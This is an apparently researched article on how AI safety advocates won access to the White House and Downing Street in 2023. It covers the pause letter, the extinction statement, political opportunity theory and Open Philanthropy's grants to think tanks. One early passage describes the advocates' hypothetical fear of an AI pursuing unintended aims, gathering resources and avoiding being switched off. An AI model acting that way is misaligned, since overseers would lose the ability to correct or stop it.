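# How AI safety advocates gained access to government in Washington and London in 2023

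## AI safety advocates before 2023 and the public alarm after ChatGPT

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press governments to act on catastrophic or existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Until 2023 they were a small network with little public standing. That year they gained unusual access to the White House and Downing Street, and four results followed. Leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in July, and President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI at the end of October. In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government built up a Frontier AI Taskforce and hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in early November.

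Why governments listened is disputed. Sociologists who study social movements look for political opportunities, which are outside conditions that raise a movement's chances, such as allies in senior positions, a president or prime minister willing to listen, or a split among powerful people. Two rival explanations don't depend on such conditions. One is that ChatGPT alarmed the public and politicians had to respond. The other is that the AI companies encouraged the attention because it served their interests. The advocates had little before ChatGPT, and judging between these explanations depends a good deal on that starting point and on the order of events.

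### The advocates at the end of 2022

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The advocates' main fear was that a system more capable than people might pursue an aim its developers did not intend. Developers train a model on data and feedback instead of writing its rules line by line, so they cannot learn its aims by reading its code. A system with an unintended aim would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any aim, and people might then be unable to correct it. Advocates also feared misuse, such as someone using a capable model to design a biological weapon. In 2023 the British government adopted the term "frontier AI" for the systems at issue, which it defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

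Research groups had worked on these problems for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky works, was the most pessimistic about them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Two British think tanks, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, worked on policy. Other advocates were worried about the products of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and worked on safety at those companies.

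Much of the money and many of the recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members and funders put risk from AI first, partly because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to EA, was the largest funder. Some advocates had no ties to EA, and several of the best known in 2023 came to the cause late, from mainstream computer science.

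None of this amounted to a popular movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game", in which advocates took jobs in AI companies, government offices and think tanks and argued for caution from there. The article cites a report in which Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, found most AI safety advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It also lists what the inside game won from governments, all of it in 2023 or later: Biden's executive order, Britain's AI safety institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act.

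At the end of 2022, AI safety advocates were far from the centre of the American policy debate. That October, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists its five principles as safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to the automated system. Only the first comes near the advocates' concerns, and none deals with loss of control. Dragos Tudorache, an unfriendly observer of Britain who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, is quoted in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) as saying that before the spring of 2023 "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in the British Parliament and government.

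### ChatGPT as a focusing event

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The usual examples are accidents and disasters. ChatGPT's release was an unusual one because nothing had gone wrong, and people became uneasy about AI largely by using a popular product.

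There is good evidence that the alarm reached the top of government. Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, told reporters in May that Biden "has been extensively briefed on ChatGPT and knows how it works", according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*. By then, people in many fields were warning about AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023) called such warnings "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era" and named the businessman Elon Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky among those issuing them.

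ChatGPT mostly stirred fears other than the advocates' worry about extinction. Schools and universities worried about cheating. Thousands of people believed a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* mentioned alongside the chatbot's ability to write convincing false news. Commentators expected office jobs to be lost. Politicians could have responded to all these fears with rules on disinformation, employment or privacy, without mentioning extinction. ChatGPT can therefore explain why governments felt they had to act on AI in 2023 much better than it can explain why they took up the particular worry of a small network.

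### The pause letter, March 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. About two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, put out an open letter. The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 29 March, the day Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

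The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance. The letter also called for new AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The American measures later that year included watermarking and oversight of large-scale computing.

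The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* drew on more than one school of thought. In one paragraph, it asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away jobs, and whether they should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It cites both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the present harms of language models.

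More than 1,000 technologists and researchers initially signed the letter, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later reached 31,810. Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few of the early signatures came from the leading AI companies. Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger. In his own article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium and wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

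The first official response was nearly dismissive. On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Jean-Pierre whether the government would regulate AI. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed the challenges raised in the letter. The letter's mixed contents made that answer easy to give. Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's line about everyone dying and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. She laughed, as did others in the room. She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times in the exchange and announced nothing. Fox News also asked the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, for comment and had received none after more than 24 hours.

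Biden said a little more the following week. When he met his council of science advisers on 4 April, he said it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*). He added that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. He also pointed to the Blueprint (Ambrose, 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*). The president was therefore talking about AI risk within a week of the letter, though in the terms his administration had settled on before ChatGPT existed.

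In London, ministers published a white paper at the end of March that left AI to existing regulators. Tudorache told reporters in October that Sunak only began sounding the alarm in earnest after the letter appeared. The dates fit his account, but he was defending a European law against a British government that had chosen not to legislate, and he had no inside knowledge of Downing Street.

### Hinton's departure and the May meetings

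Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. He wrote that he left so he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he feared convincing fake images and text, the loss of jobs, and "bad actors". He had previously thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He wanted scientists to hold off expanding the technology until they knew whether they could control it.

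Hinton gave the advocates a different kind of support from a long list of names. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and had just left a company with a large stake in the technology, so it was hard to dismiss him as an outsider or accuse him of promoting his employer.

Three days later Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", as PBS's *Biden delivers remarks on artificial intelligence’s risks and opportunities* reported the following month. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held before the meeting, an official said that the aim was a frank discussion of risks in "current and near-term AI development". These accounts don't link the meeting to Hinton,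 and three days would have been short notice for four chief executives.

Sunak held a similar meeting on 24 May with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the resulting joint statement used different language. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), he and the executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding and later became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The best-known warning about extinction, which all three executives signed, came out six days after the meeting, so its publication did not prompt Downing Street to mention existential threats in an official text.

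### The statement on extinction, 30 May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement of 22 words on 30 May. Its signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not propose a pause, a regulator or a law.

The text was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message. He wanted people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies to be able to sign the same text. His team showed it first to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and then to the AI companies, where some employees added their names. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in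 private.

More than 350 people signed the statement at its launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Hinton, Bengio and a third Turing Award winner, the cryptographer Martin Hellman. AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed. No leader of Meta signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

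The signatures gave the sentence weight but also made people suspicious of it, because some came from executives who were racing to build the technology and were now asking the world to treat it like nuclear war. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether this was a marketing ploy. The sceptics had reason to question the executives' motives, but a wish for publicity cannot explain why Hinton and the academics with no product to sell also signed.

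By the end of May, officials no longer laughed at such warnings. On 31 May a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. "Yes, we're taking this extremely seriously", he replied, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Two months earlier the council had not answered a question about the pause letter. The tone had changed, but Kirby did not go as far as endorsing the warning. He spoke of "promise" and "peril" in general, pointed to the meeting with the chief executives, and did not use the word extinction. The next day, Biden told graduating Air Force cadets about scientists' worries that AI could overtake human thinking, Fox News reported.

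Sunak, who had met the chief executives the week before, went further by sharing the statement on Twitter and writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that "People will be concerned by the reports that AI poses an existential risk", and that he wanted to reassure them. This is the most direct sign from either leader that public worry was on his mind, though politicians often cite public concern to justify what they already mean to do. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported that his adviser Matt Clifford, who was helping to set up the taskforce, gave his own warning on 5 June.

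The statement stayed in use longer in London than in Washington. Biden met AI experts in San Francisco on 20 June and warned of disinformation and job losses, according to the American Presidency Project's press round-up. Sunak quoted the statement in full in his speech of 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, and said that he agreed with it, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*. His officials were more guarded. City AM's *No10* quoted a government paper for the summit that found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, while experts in the Government Office for Science thought such an outcome "highly unlikely". Both governments had seen the same chatbot and the same open letters, so the difference in their responses suggests that alarm alone did not set their course.

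### What the polls can show

Polls are only modestly useful for measuring the alarm. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its release of 30 May that 61 per cent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. It took this as proof of "growing public sentiment", but a single figure cannot show growth. The release does not include the pollster, sample size or question wording, and the centre had an obvious interest in the result.

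In a 2023 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, 62 per cent of British respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Transformer reports this figure without the sample size. The result suggests that a British prime minister who promised to supervise AI risked little with voters. It doesn't measure concern about extinction, since a person might want regulation because of privacy, fraud or jobs. The majority also wanted laws, which Sunak declined to rush. Both polls are consistent with a public that was uneasy and would tolerate action, but neither shows that voters were demanding a taskforce for frontier AI or a summit about losing control of it.

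### Calendar, March to November 2023

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | San Francisco | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | International | The Future of Life Institute's pause letter becomes public |
| End of March | London | Ministers publish a white paper that relies on existing regulators |
| 30 March | Washington | Jean-Pierre answers questions on the letter with a "comprehensive process" |
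| 4 April | Washington | Biden discusses AI with his science advisers |
| 1 May | International | Hinton announces that he has left Google |
| 4 May | Washington | Harris and Biden meet four AI chief executives |
| 16 May | Washington | Altman calls for regulation of AI before a Senate subcommittee |
| 24 May | London | Sunak meets three AI chief executives; the joint statement mentions "existential threats" |
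| 30 May | International | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 31 May | Washington | Kirby says that the government takes the warning "extremely seriously" |
| 5 June | London | Clifford warns of AI-assisted weapons |
| 7–8 June | Washington | Sunak visits Biden and announces a global AI summit |
| 18 June | London | The government names the investor Ian Hogarth as chair of its taskforce |
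| 20 June | San Francisco | Biden meets AI experts |
| 21 July | Washington | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 26 October | London | Sunak quotes the extinction statement and announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October | Washington | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Park | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit |

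## What a political opportunity is and how it is tested

Political opportunity theory attributes a movement's success to the political conditions around it. These conditions could explain why Washington and London responded differently. They can help or hinder a movement, and they can affect its ability to mobilise supporters or its influence on policy.

Political opportunity theory is about the political setting in which protest movements act. Scholars developed it from the 1970s onwards, partly to correct earlier work. In the 1950s, scholars with Nazism in mind had treated protest movements as irrational outbursts by people cut off from ordinary civic life. After the 1960s, many scholars saw protest as a sensible tactic for people with little influence. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004) describes how researchers then studied the way organisers recruited supporters, but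 treated the political setting as a constant.

### Open and closed governments

*The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger, 1972) was the first study to use the idea explicitly. Eisinger called a city's government open if different groups could win representation and officials responded to their demands, and closed if a few people held power and officials ignored everyone else. Protest might increase as government became more closed, because frustrated groups would have no other outlet. Or it might peak in cities with a mixture of open and closed features, where people could see that officials might give way but found change too slow.

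Eisinger's assistants read six months of local newspapers from 1968 in 43 cities and found 120 protests against city authorities. Eisinger left out riots, though later writers, including Meyer, describe his work as a study of them. He argued that protesters try to limit the harmful consequences of their actions while rioters disregard them, and earlier researchers had found that riots depended on little more than the size of a city's black population.

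Protest was more common in cities with an elected mayor, which Eisinger counted as an open feature. Eleven of these 17 cities had three or more protests, compared with 8 of the 26 cities run by an appointed manager. Protest was also more common where fewer residents worked as managers, proprietors and officials. He counted this as a closed feature because he took it as a sign that a small group held most of the resources for exercising power. Together, the findings fitted a pattern in which protest peaks in partly open cities better than one in which it rises or falls steadily with openness, but the fit was loose. The form of government accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in protest between cities.

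Eisinger also found that officials met or spoke to the protesters in 69 of the 120 cases and made concessions in 18. A reported meeting at the White House or Downing Street in 2023 therefore doesn't by itself show that AI safety advocates won a concession.

The sociologist Charles Tilly made the curve into a general theory in 1978. He argued that a group with routine and effective ways of reaching the authorities seldom protests, because easier methods work, and that a heavily repressed group cannot organise at all. Protest is most frequent between these extremes. AI safety advocates were near the open end of the curve in 2023 and, as Tilly would have expected, they mostly wrote letters, attended meetings and took jobs in government.

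Doug McAdam's 1982 book followed the American civil rights movement over several decades. The collapse of the Southern cotton economy, black migration to Northern cities and a decline in lynching made African Americans' votes more valuable to politicians and made it less dangerous for them to organise. The Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools and supportive statements by Presidents Kennedy and Johnson encouraged them further. McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, stresses that such conditions are not enough, because people also need organisations through which to act, a shared grievance and a shared hope that acting together will help. The AI safety advocates already had research groups, their main funder and a shared fear before ChatGPT appeared, so the change in 2023 more likely came from outside the movement.

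*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Herbert Kitschelt, 1986) compared campaigns against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It sorted the four states by how open they were to citizens' demands (input) and how well they could carry out policy (output). In Meyer's summary, openness shaped the campaigners' strategy, as they worked through institutions that admitted them and confronted those that didn't. The state's ability to carry out policy shaped what they achieved. That ability matters for 2023 because a British prime minister with a parliamentary majority can do more by his own decision than an American president who faces a hostile chamber of Congress.

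### The five main dimensions

The most widely used definition comes from the political scientist Sidney Tarrow, who described political opportunities as "consistent – but not necessarily formal or permanent – dimensions of the political environment" that encourage people to act together by changing how likely they think success is. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, lists eight factors drawn from Tarrow's work. Five are set out below, and the other three concern the strength of the state, clumsy or illegitimate repression, and support from abroad.

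| Dimension | Meaning | Application to well-connected professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A group's ways of reaching the people who decide. Executive openness is the readiness of a president, prime minister or their staff to hear a group's claims and act on them. | Applies, but professionals usually have some access already, so the question is whether it reached higher than before |
| Elite allies | People or bodies with money, office or standing who use it to advance the movement's claims | Applies well, provided that the allies are not simply members of the movement |
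| Elite division | Disagreement among powerful actors that leads some of them to side with the movement | Applies well, since scientists, companies and ministries can all disagree about a technical risk |
| Stability of alignments | How firmly voters and factions keep to their parties and leaders. When these ties loosen, leaders look for new support. | Applies weakly, because a small network brings few votes |
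| Repression | Force, arrests or legal penalties that make action costly | Hardly applies, because neither government was trying to suppress the advocates |

The requirement for allies is the hardest to apply. If a movement's funder pays for an adviser's post, the adviser's help is partly the result of the movement's work, so it is misleading to call it a favourable condition that the movement happened to find. Someone with no earlier tie to the movement who becomes convinced and then uses their office to help is fully an ally. Many people in a professional network fall between these two cases.

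### What kind of opportunity, and for what

By the end of the twentieth century, scholars were using "political opportunity" to describe very different conditions. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, tried to clarify the term by drawing three distinctions.

Political openings can be general or issue-specific. A change of governing party is a general opening because it may help many groups at once. The decline in lynching was issue-specific because it made organising safer for African Americans but did nothing for environmentalists. A prime minister's personal interest in AI is also issue-specific.

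They also distinguished structural changes from signals. A structural change alters what a group can do, as when a law removes barriers to voting. A signal affects what people perceive. For example, a line in a president's speech may convince activists that the moment is right even if no rule has changed. The National Security Council's spokesman gave the advocates a signal when he said that the government took the extinction warning "extremely seriously", while the creation of a taskforce with £100 million to spend was a structural change.

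Meyer and Minkoff also held that an opportunity to mobilise is different from an opportunity to change policy. Meyer found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons reached their widest audiences when the government seemed most hostile, which was when they had the least chance of getting the policies they wanted. Visible activism was least likely when a president welcomed them into the White House. Because the AI safety advocates did not mobilise large numbers of people in 2023, the outcome to explain is policy. Most research on political opportunity deals with protest, so its findings apply to this case only indirectly.

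### The civil rights study of 2004

Meyer and Minkoff analysed yearly figures on African-American activism from 1955 to 1985 to show what difference the distinctions made. They wanted to explain three outcomes: the number of protests, the number of new civil rights organisations, and the budget of the US Commission on Civil Rights, their measure of policy. An average year had about 43 protests and three new organisations.

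Meyer and Minkoff built separate statistical models for structures and signals. The structural conditions included the years after the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, black voter registration and federal civil rights spending. The signals included the number of black members of Congress, favourable Supreme Court rulings, press coverage, and whether the president spoke positively of civil rights in the annual State of the Union address. Both models also included general conditions, such as the size of the Democratic majority in the House of Representatives and the president's party. They compared nearly all the signals with outcomes a year later, to allow time for people to act on the news.

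The results differed by outcome:

- Protest was 76 per cent more frequent under a Democratic president and less frequent when civil rights spending was higher. In the signal model, each additional black member of Congress went with a 15 per cent fall in protest.
- Activists founded more organisations under Democratic presidents and in election years. They founded fewer when the president had publicly taken up civil rights.
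- The commission's budget was higher after the laws of the mid-1960s, in years with more protest, and under Democratic presidents, who were worth about $1.2 million a year at 1982 prices. None of the signals had a detectable effect on it.

Turnover in Congress, a common measure of unstable alignments, had no detectable effect on any of the three. The president's party was the only condition that helped all of them. Meyer and Minkoff treat the president's party as a measure of allies in power, but it could just as well measure how open the executive is, and the two cannot be distinguished using a yearly count.

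This is useful evidence that policy depends more on who governs than on encouraging words, but it is weaker than it looks from the figures. The study covers only 31 years, which is few for models with this many conditions, and the budget of one commission is a narrow measure of civil rights policy. Ramos makes a more basic objection in *Opportunity for Whom?*, which is that Meyer and Minkoff compared structural conditions with outcomes in the same year, so their structural model shows that the two went together but not which came first. The finding about parties also can't be applied directly to 2023, when a Democratic president and a Conservative prime minister both took up the advocates' concerns.

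### Objections to the theory

In 1996 William Gamson and Meyer warned that the concept of political opportunity could become "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment". If any helpful circumstance can count as an opportunity, a researcher who starts from a successful movement will always find one. Meyer's review gives reason to worry about this, because scholars have added party positions, rival movements, international alliances and even the prospect of personal attachments to the list, and seldom remove anything. He recommends also looking for missed opportunities, meaning favourable conditions that nobody used.

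In *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003) addressed the complaint that the theory is ad hoc by using yearly measures over half a century. They reported that divided government, in which different parties hold different branches, widened the opportunities for protest. Yet Goldstone describes a study of American student protest in which Nella van Dyke found fewer protests in states with divided government than in those under united Democratic control. Clear measures make the theory testable, but studies so far disagree on whether divisions among elites create opportunities for protest.

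Jeff Goodwin and James Jasper, the theory's best-known critics, argue that it tries to explain too much, because it leaves little room for activists' own choices, and explains too little, because its mechanical account doesn't fit many movements. Meyer replies that a movement is a coalition in which some members make the same demand whatever the circumstances, while others adjust to what seems possible. In 2023 Yudkowsky demanded a moratorium, while Hendrycks wrote a statement that company executives could sign. External conditions may decide which approach succeeds, but they cannot explain why Hendrycks chose his.

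Meyer lists 11 studies that tested the theory against alternatives. Five supported it, four did not and two had mixed results. Only two of the 11 tried to explain policy. In one, sympathetic allies helped homeless people's groups influence American cities. In the other, changing ideas about women's roles did more than formal openings in government to win women the vote.

Goodwin organised a broader test, in which specialists judged whether four conditions had been important in the rise of movements in fifty cases, from the French Revolution to the Taliban. *Are Protestors Opportunists?*, the conclusion to the book *Contention in Context*, reports the results. Elite divisions and elite allies each clearly mattered in 24 cases. Increasing access mattered in only eight, and declining repression in seven. None of the four conditions mattered in 19 cases.

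The theory did worst in full democracies, like the United States and Britain in 2023. The table classes 22 cases as fully democratic, all of them American, and 13 of these showed none of the four conditions. Excluding four purely cultural movements, such as hip-hop and Alcoholics Anonymous, nine of the remaining 18 showed none. Meyer reviewed an earlier version of the project, covering 100 books, and pointed out that the specialists relied on authors who had often not looked for political opportunities, and that different readers coded the same material differently. The specialists were also explaining how movements arose, and a condition that does little to start a movement may still help it change a law.

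Two of the dimensions, elite allies and elite divisions, are also hard to separate. They appeared together in 18 of the coded cases, three-quarters of the total for each. The overlap makes sense because a minister who breaks with colleagues to support a movement is evidence of both. So finding an ally in government doesn't show whether a wider split among powerful people was necessary.

Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* provides better evidence on policy. It examines campaigns against nuclear power in 18 wealthy countries before the Chernobyl accident. Elite conflict, public opinion, political institutions and the feasibility of the campaigners' goals all shaped the campaigns' effect on nuclear programmes. Which political opportunities mattered depended on the goal, so the condition that secured a voluntary promise from companies in 2023 may differ from the one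 that secured a new public body.

McAdam has criticised scholars who used the theory, himself included, for paying too little attention to threats, which can also move people to act, especially in democracies. He adds that neither a threat nor an opportunity has any effect until people interpret it as one. Both points are sensible, but they could make an already broad concept even broader. If the fear that followed ChatGPT counts as a political opportunity, the theory would include its main rival explanation, and no evidence could decide between them. A meaningful comparison therefore has to exclude public alarm from the list of opportunities.

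### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different account of sudden policy change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams: problems that need attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political events such as elections. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a short time to join the three. People with a proposal ready can then present it as a solution to the current problem.

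Kingdon's theory explains how an issue and a solution reach the top of a government's agenda. Political opportunity theory concerns the prospects of a particular group, and the conditions it describes may last for decades. The two overlap when a new leader takes office, which can both open a policy window and improve a group's prospects. But ChatGPT's release could open a policy window for everyone with a view on AI, and political opportunity may help explain why safety advocates benefited more than others. Kingdon would also look at how ready their proposals were, which depends on a movement's own preparation.

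Meyer and Minkoff found that presidential attention seemed to encourage protest and discourage the founding of organisations. They use the idea of a policy window to interpret this, suggesting that activists expected the attention to be brief and so pressed their demands at once instead of building organisations that would take years to produce results.

### A movement or a lobby

Political opportunity theory grew out of studies of people whom governments excluded, but AI safety advocates had a wealthy foundation's backing and the signatures of leading company executives. Eisinger defined protest as disruptive collective action that gives bargaining power to "relatively powerless people". The advocates of 2023 were hardly protesters by that definition.

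Goldstone thinks scholars have drawn too sharp a line between movements and ordinary politics. He calls the division into insiders who do politics and outsiders who protest "a caricature with little relation to reality", because the same people often do both. Environmental activists in Germany became members of parliament and ministers, and leaders of the American movement for AIDS research took seats on government regulatory bodies. The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol, combined street demonstrations with referendum campaigns on its way to national prohibition. Goldstone instead places groups on a continuum of access to government and says they can move up or down it quickly.

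Goldstone's argument makes it reasonable to treat the advocates as a movement. They had a common cause and organisations that outlasted any single campaign, and they issued public statements asking large numbers of people to show their support. But Goldstone's examples combined outside pressure with inside influence, and the advocates relied far more on influence. He also expects protest to grow along with access, whereas the advocates gained access in 2023 with little street protest. In that respect they fit Tilly's curve better than Goldstone's account, though one movement in one year is not enough evidence to decide between the two.

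AI safety advocates are best described as the insider end of a movement, using many of a lobby's methods. A well-funded lobby may succeed through money, expertise and personal contacts without any change in its surroundings. Political opportunity theory therefore helps explain the advocates' access only if a condition outside their control changed and made their usual methods work better.

Goldstone also insists that what causes a movement to emerge differs from what causes it to succeed. The advocates had emerged years earlier, so research on why movements begin does little to explain why governments listened to them in 2023.

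### Evidence that a condition caused a policy

The first step is to establish the order of events. As Ramos argues, a cause must come before its effect, so an adviser who arrived after ministers had settled a policy cannot have caused it. A condition that had held unchanged for years may have been necessary, but it cannot by itself explain why governments acted in 2023.

A condition that came before a decision did not necessarily cause it, since many things happened in the same few months. Stronger evidence comes from tracing the steps between them, including who proposed the measure, who drafted it, who objected and who gave way. Political scientists call this method process tracing. Documents written at the time are better evidence than later interviews, because advocates and advisers have reason to exaggerate their influence and officials may prefer to present a decision as their own.

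If allies brought the advocates' ideas into government, the policy should also contain provisions that the advocates had asked for and neither the public nor the companies were demanding. A general promise of safe AI would be weak evidence of this, because it could have come from almost anyone. Comparing this case with others provides a further check, especially those where the same condition was present but no policy followed.

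Researchers also have to define what counts as a result. Gamson distinguished recognizing a group from giving it new advantages, and officials may offer recognition instead of the change the group wants. During the Vietnam War, protest led Congress to vote more often on whether to continue the war, but did not lead it to end the war. An invitation to Downing Street, a prime minister's use of the word "existential", a budget for safety research and a legal duty on companies are therefore four separate outcomes and may have different causes.

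| Explanation | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Elite allies | An ally outside the movement proposed or defended a specific measure before ministers adopted it | Officials had settled the measure before the ally became involved |
| Executive openness | The leader or close staff sought out the advocates and overruled a more cautious department | The leader only announced what departments had already prepared |
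| Elite division | Powerful people disagreed, and one side adopted the advocates' case to strengthen its own | The measure passed with no serious disagreement, or the disagreement began afterwards |
| Public alarm | Officials cited polls, letters or press coverage when they made the decision, and the policy dealt with what the public feared | Voters feared other things, or alarm was equally high where nothing happened |
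| Company interests | Companies proposed the measure or weakened it, and its terms suited them | The measure imposed costs that the companies had opposed |

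## Funders, fellows and advisers as elite allies

The advocates' most plausible elite allies in 2023 were Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded much of their work, and a few experts who moved between government and the think tanks it supported. The foundation paid for research posts and fellowships. The people who held them gained a reputation or a place in a government office, and officials who knew little about AI then asked them for advice. Public records show the grants and appointments, but seldom whether anyone influenced a decision. Most claims that this network had such influence come from two Politico investigations, one about London in September 2023 and the other, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in October.

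### Grants to think tanks

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a small grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that studies defence. In 2019 it paid to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In 2023 it funded RAND, a much older research organisation that works largely for the American government. The table lists its grants to the three up to October 2023, as published by Open Philanthropy or by Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

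| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | August 2017 | $260,000 | Technological risks and national security | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | September 2018 | $400,352 | Outreach on technological risk, led by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 over five years | Launch of the centre | Open Philanthropy |
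| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Work by the researcher Paul Scharre on AI and security | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Training in technology policy, and a research fund | Good Ventures |
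| RAND | May 2023 | $14,000,000 | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |

Some published figures differ from those in the table. CSET put its last grant at $42 million and its total funding at over $100 million, enough to last through 2025. That total is consistent with the table, where the three CSET grants add up to about $102 million. Politico reported the biosecurity gift to RAND as $10 million. The differences may arise because the foundation sometimes revises an amount after the award, as it did for CNAS in April 2024.

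In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, and that details nobody could yet foresee would decide whether such action did good or harm. It thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or an arms race. It therefore wanted officials to have a well-informed, long-term source of advice. CSET also planned to prepare staff and students for "key roles within the policy community".

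The foundation wasn't asking for regulation at that point. It wrote that heavy government involvement in AI "could be premature and might be harmful", and it listed the possibility that CSET might draw lawmakers' attention too early as one of the grant's risks. Four years later, several people at organisations it funded were asking Congress to license advanced AI. The early grants paid for a position from which to give advice rather than for a particular law.

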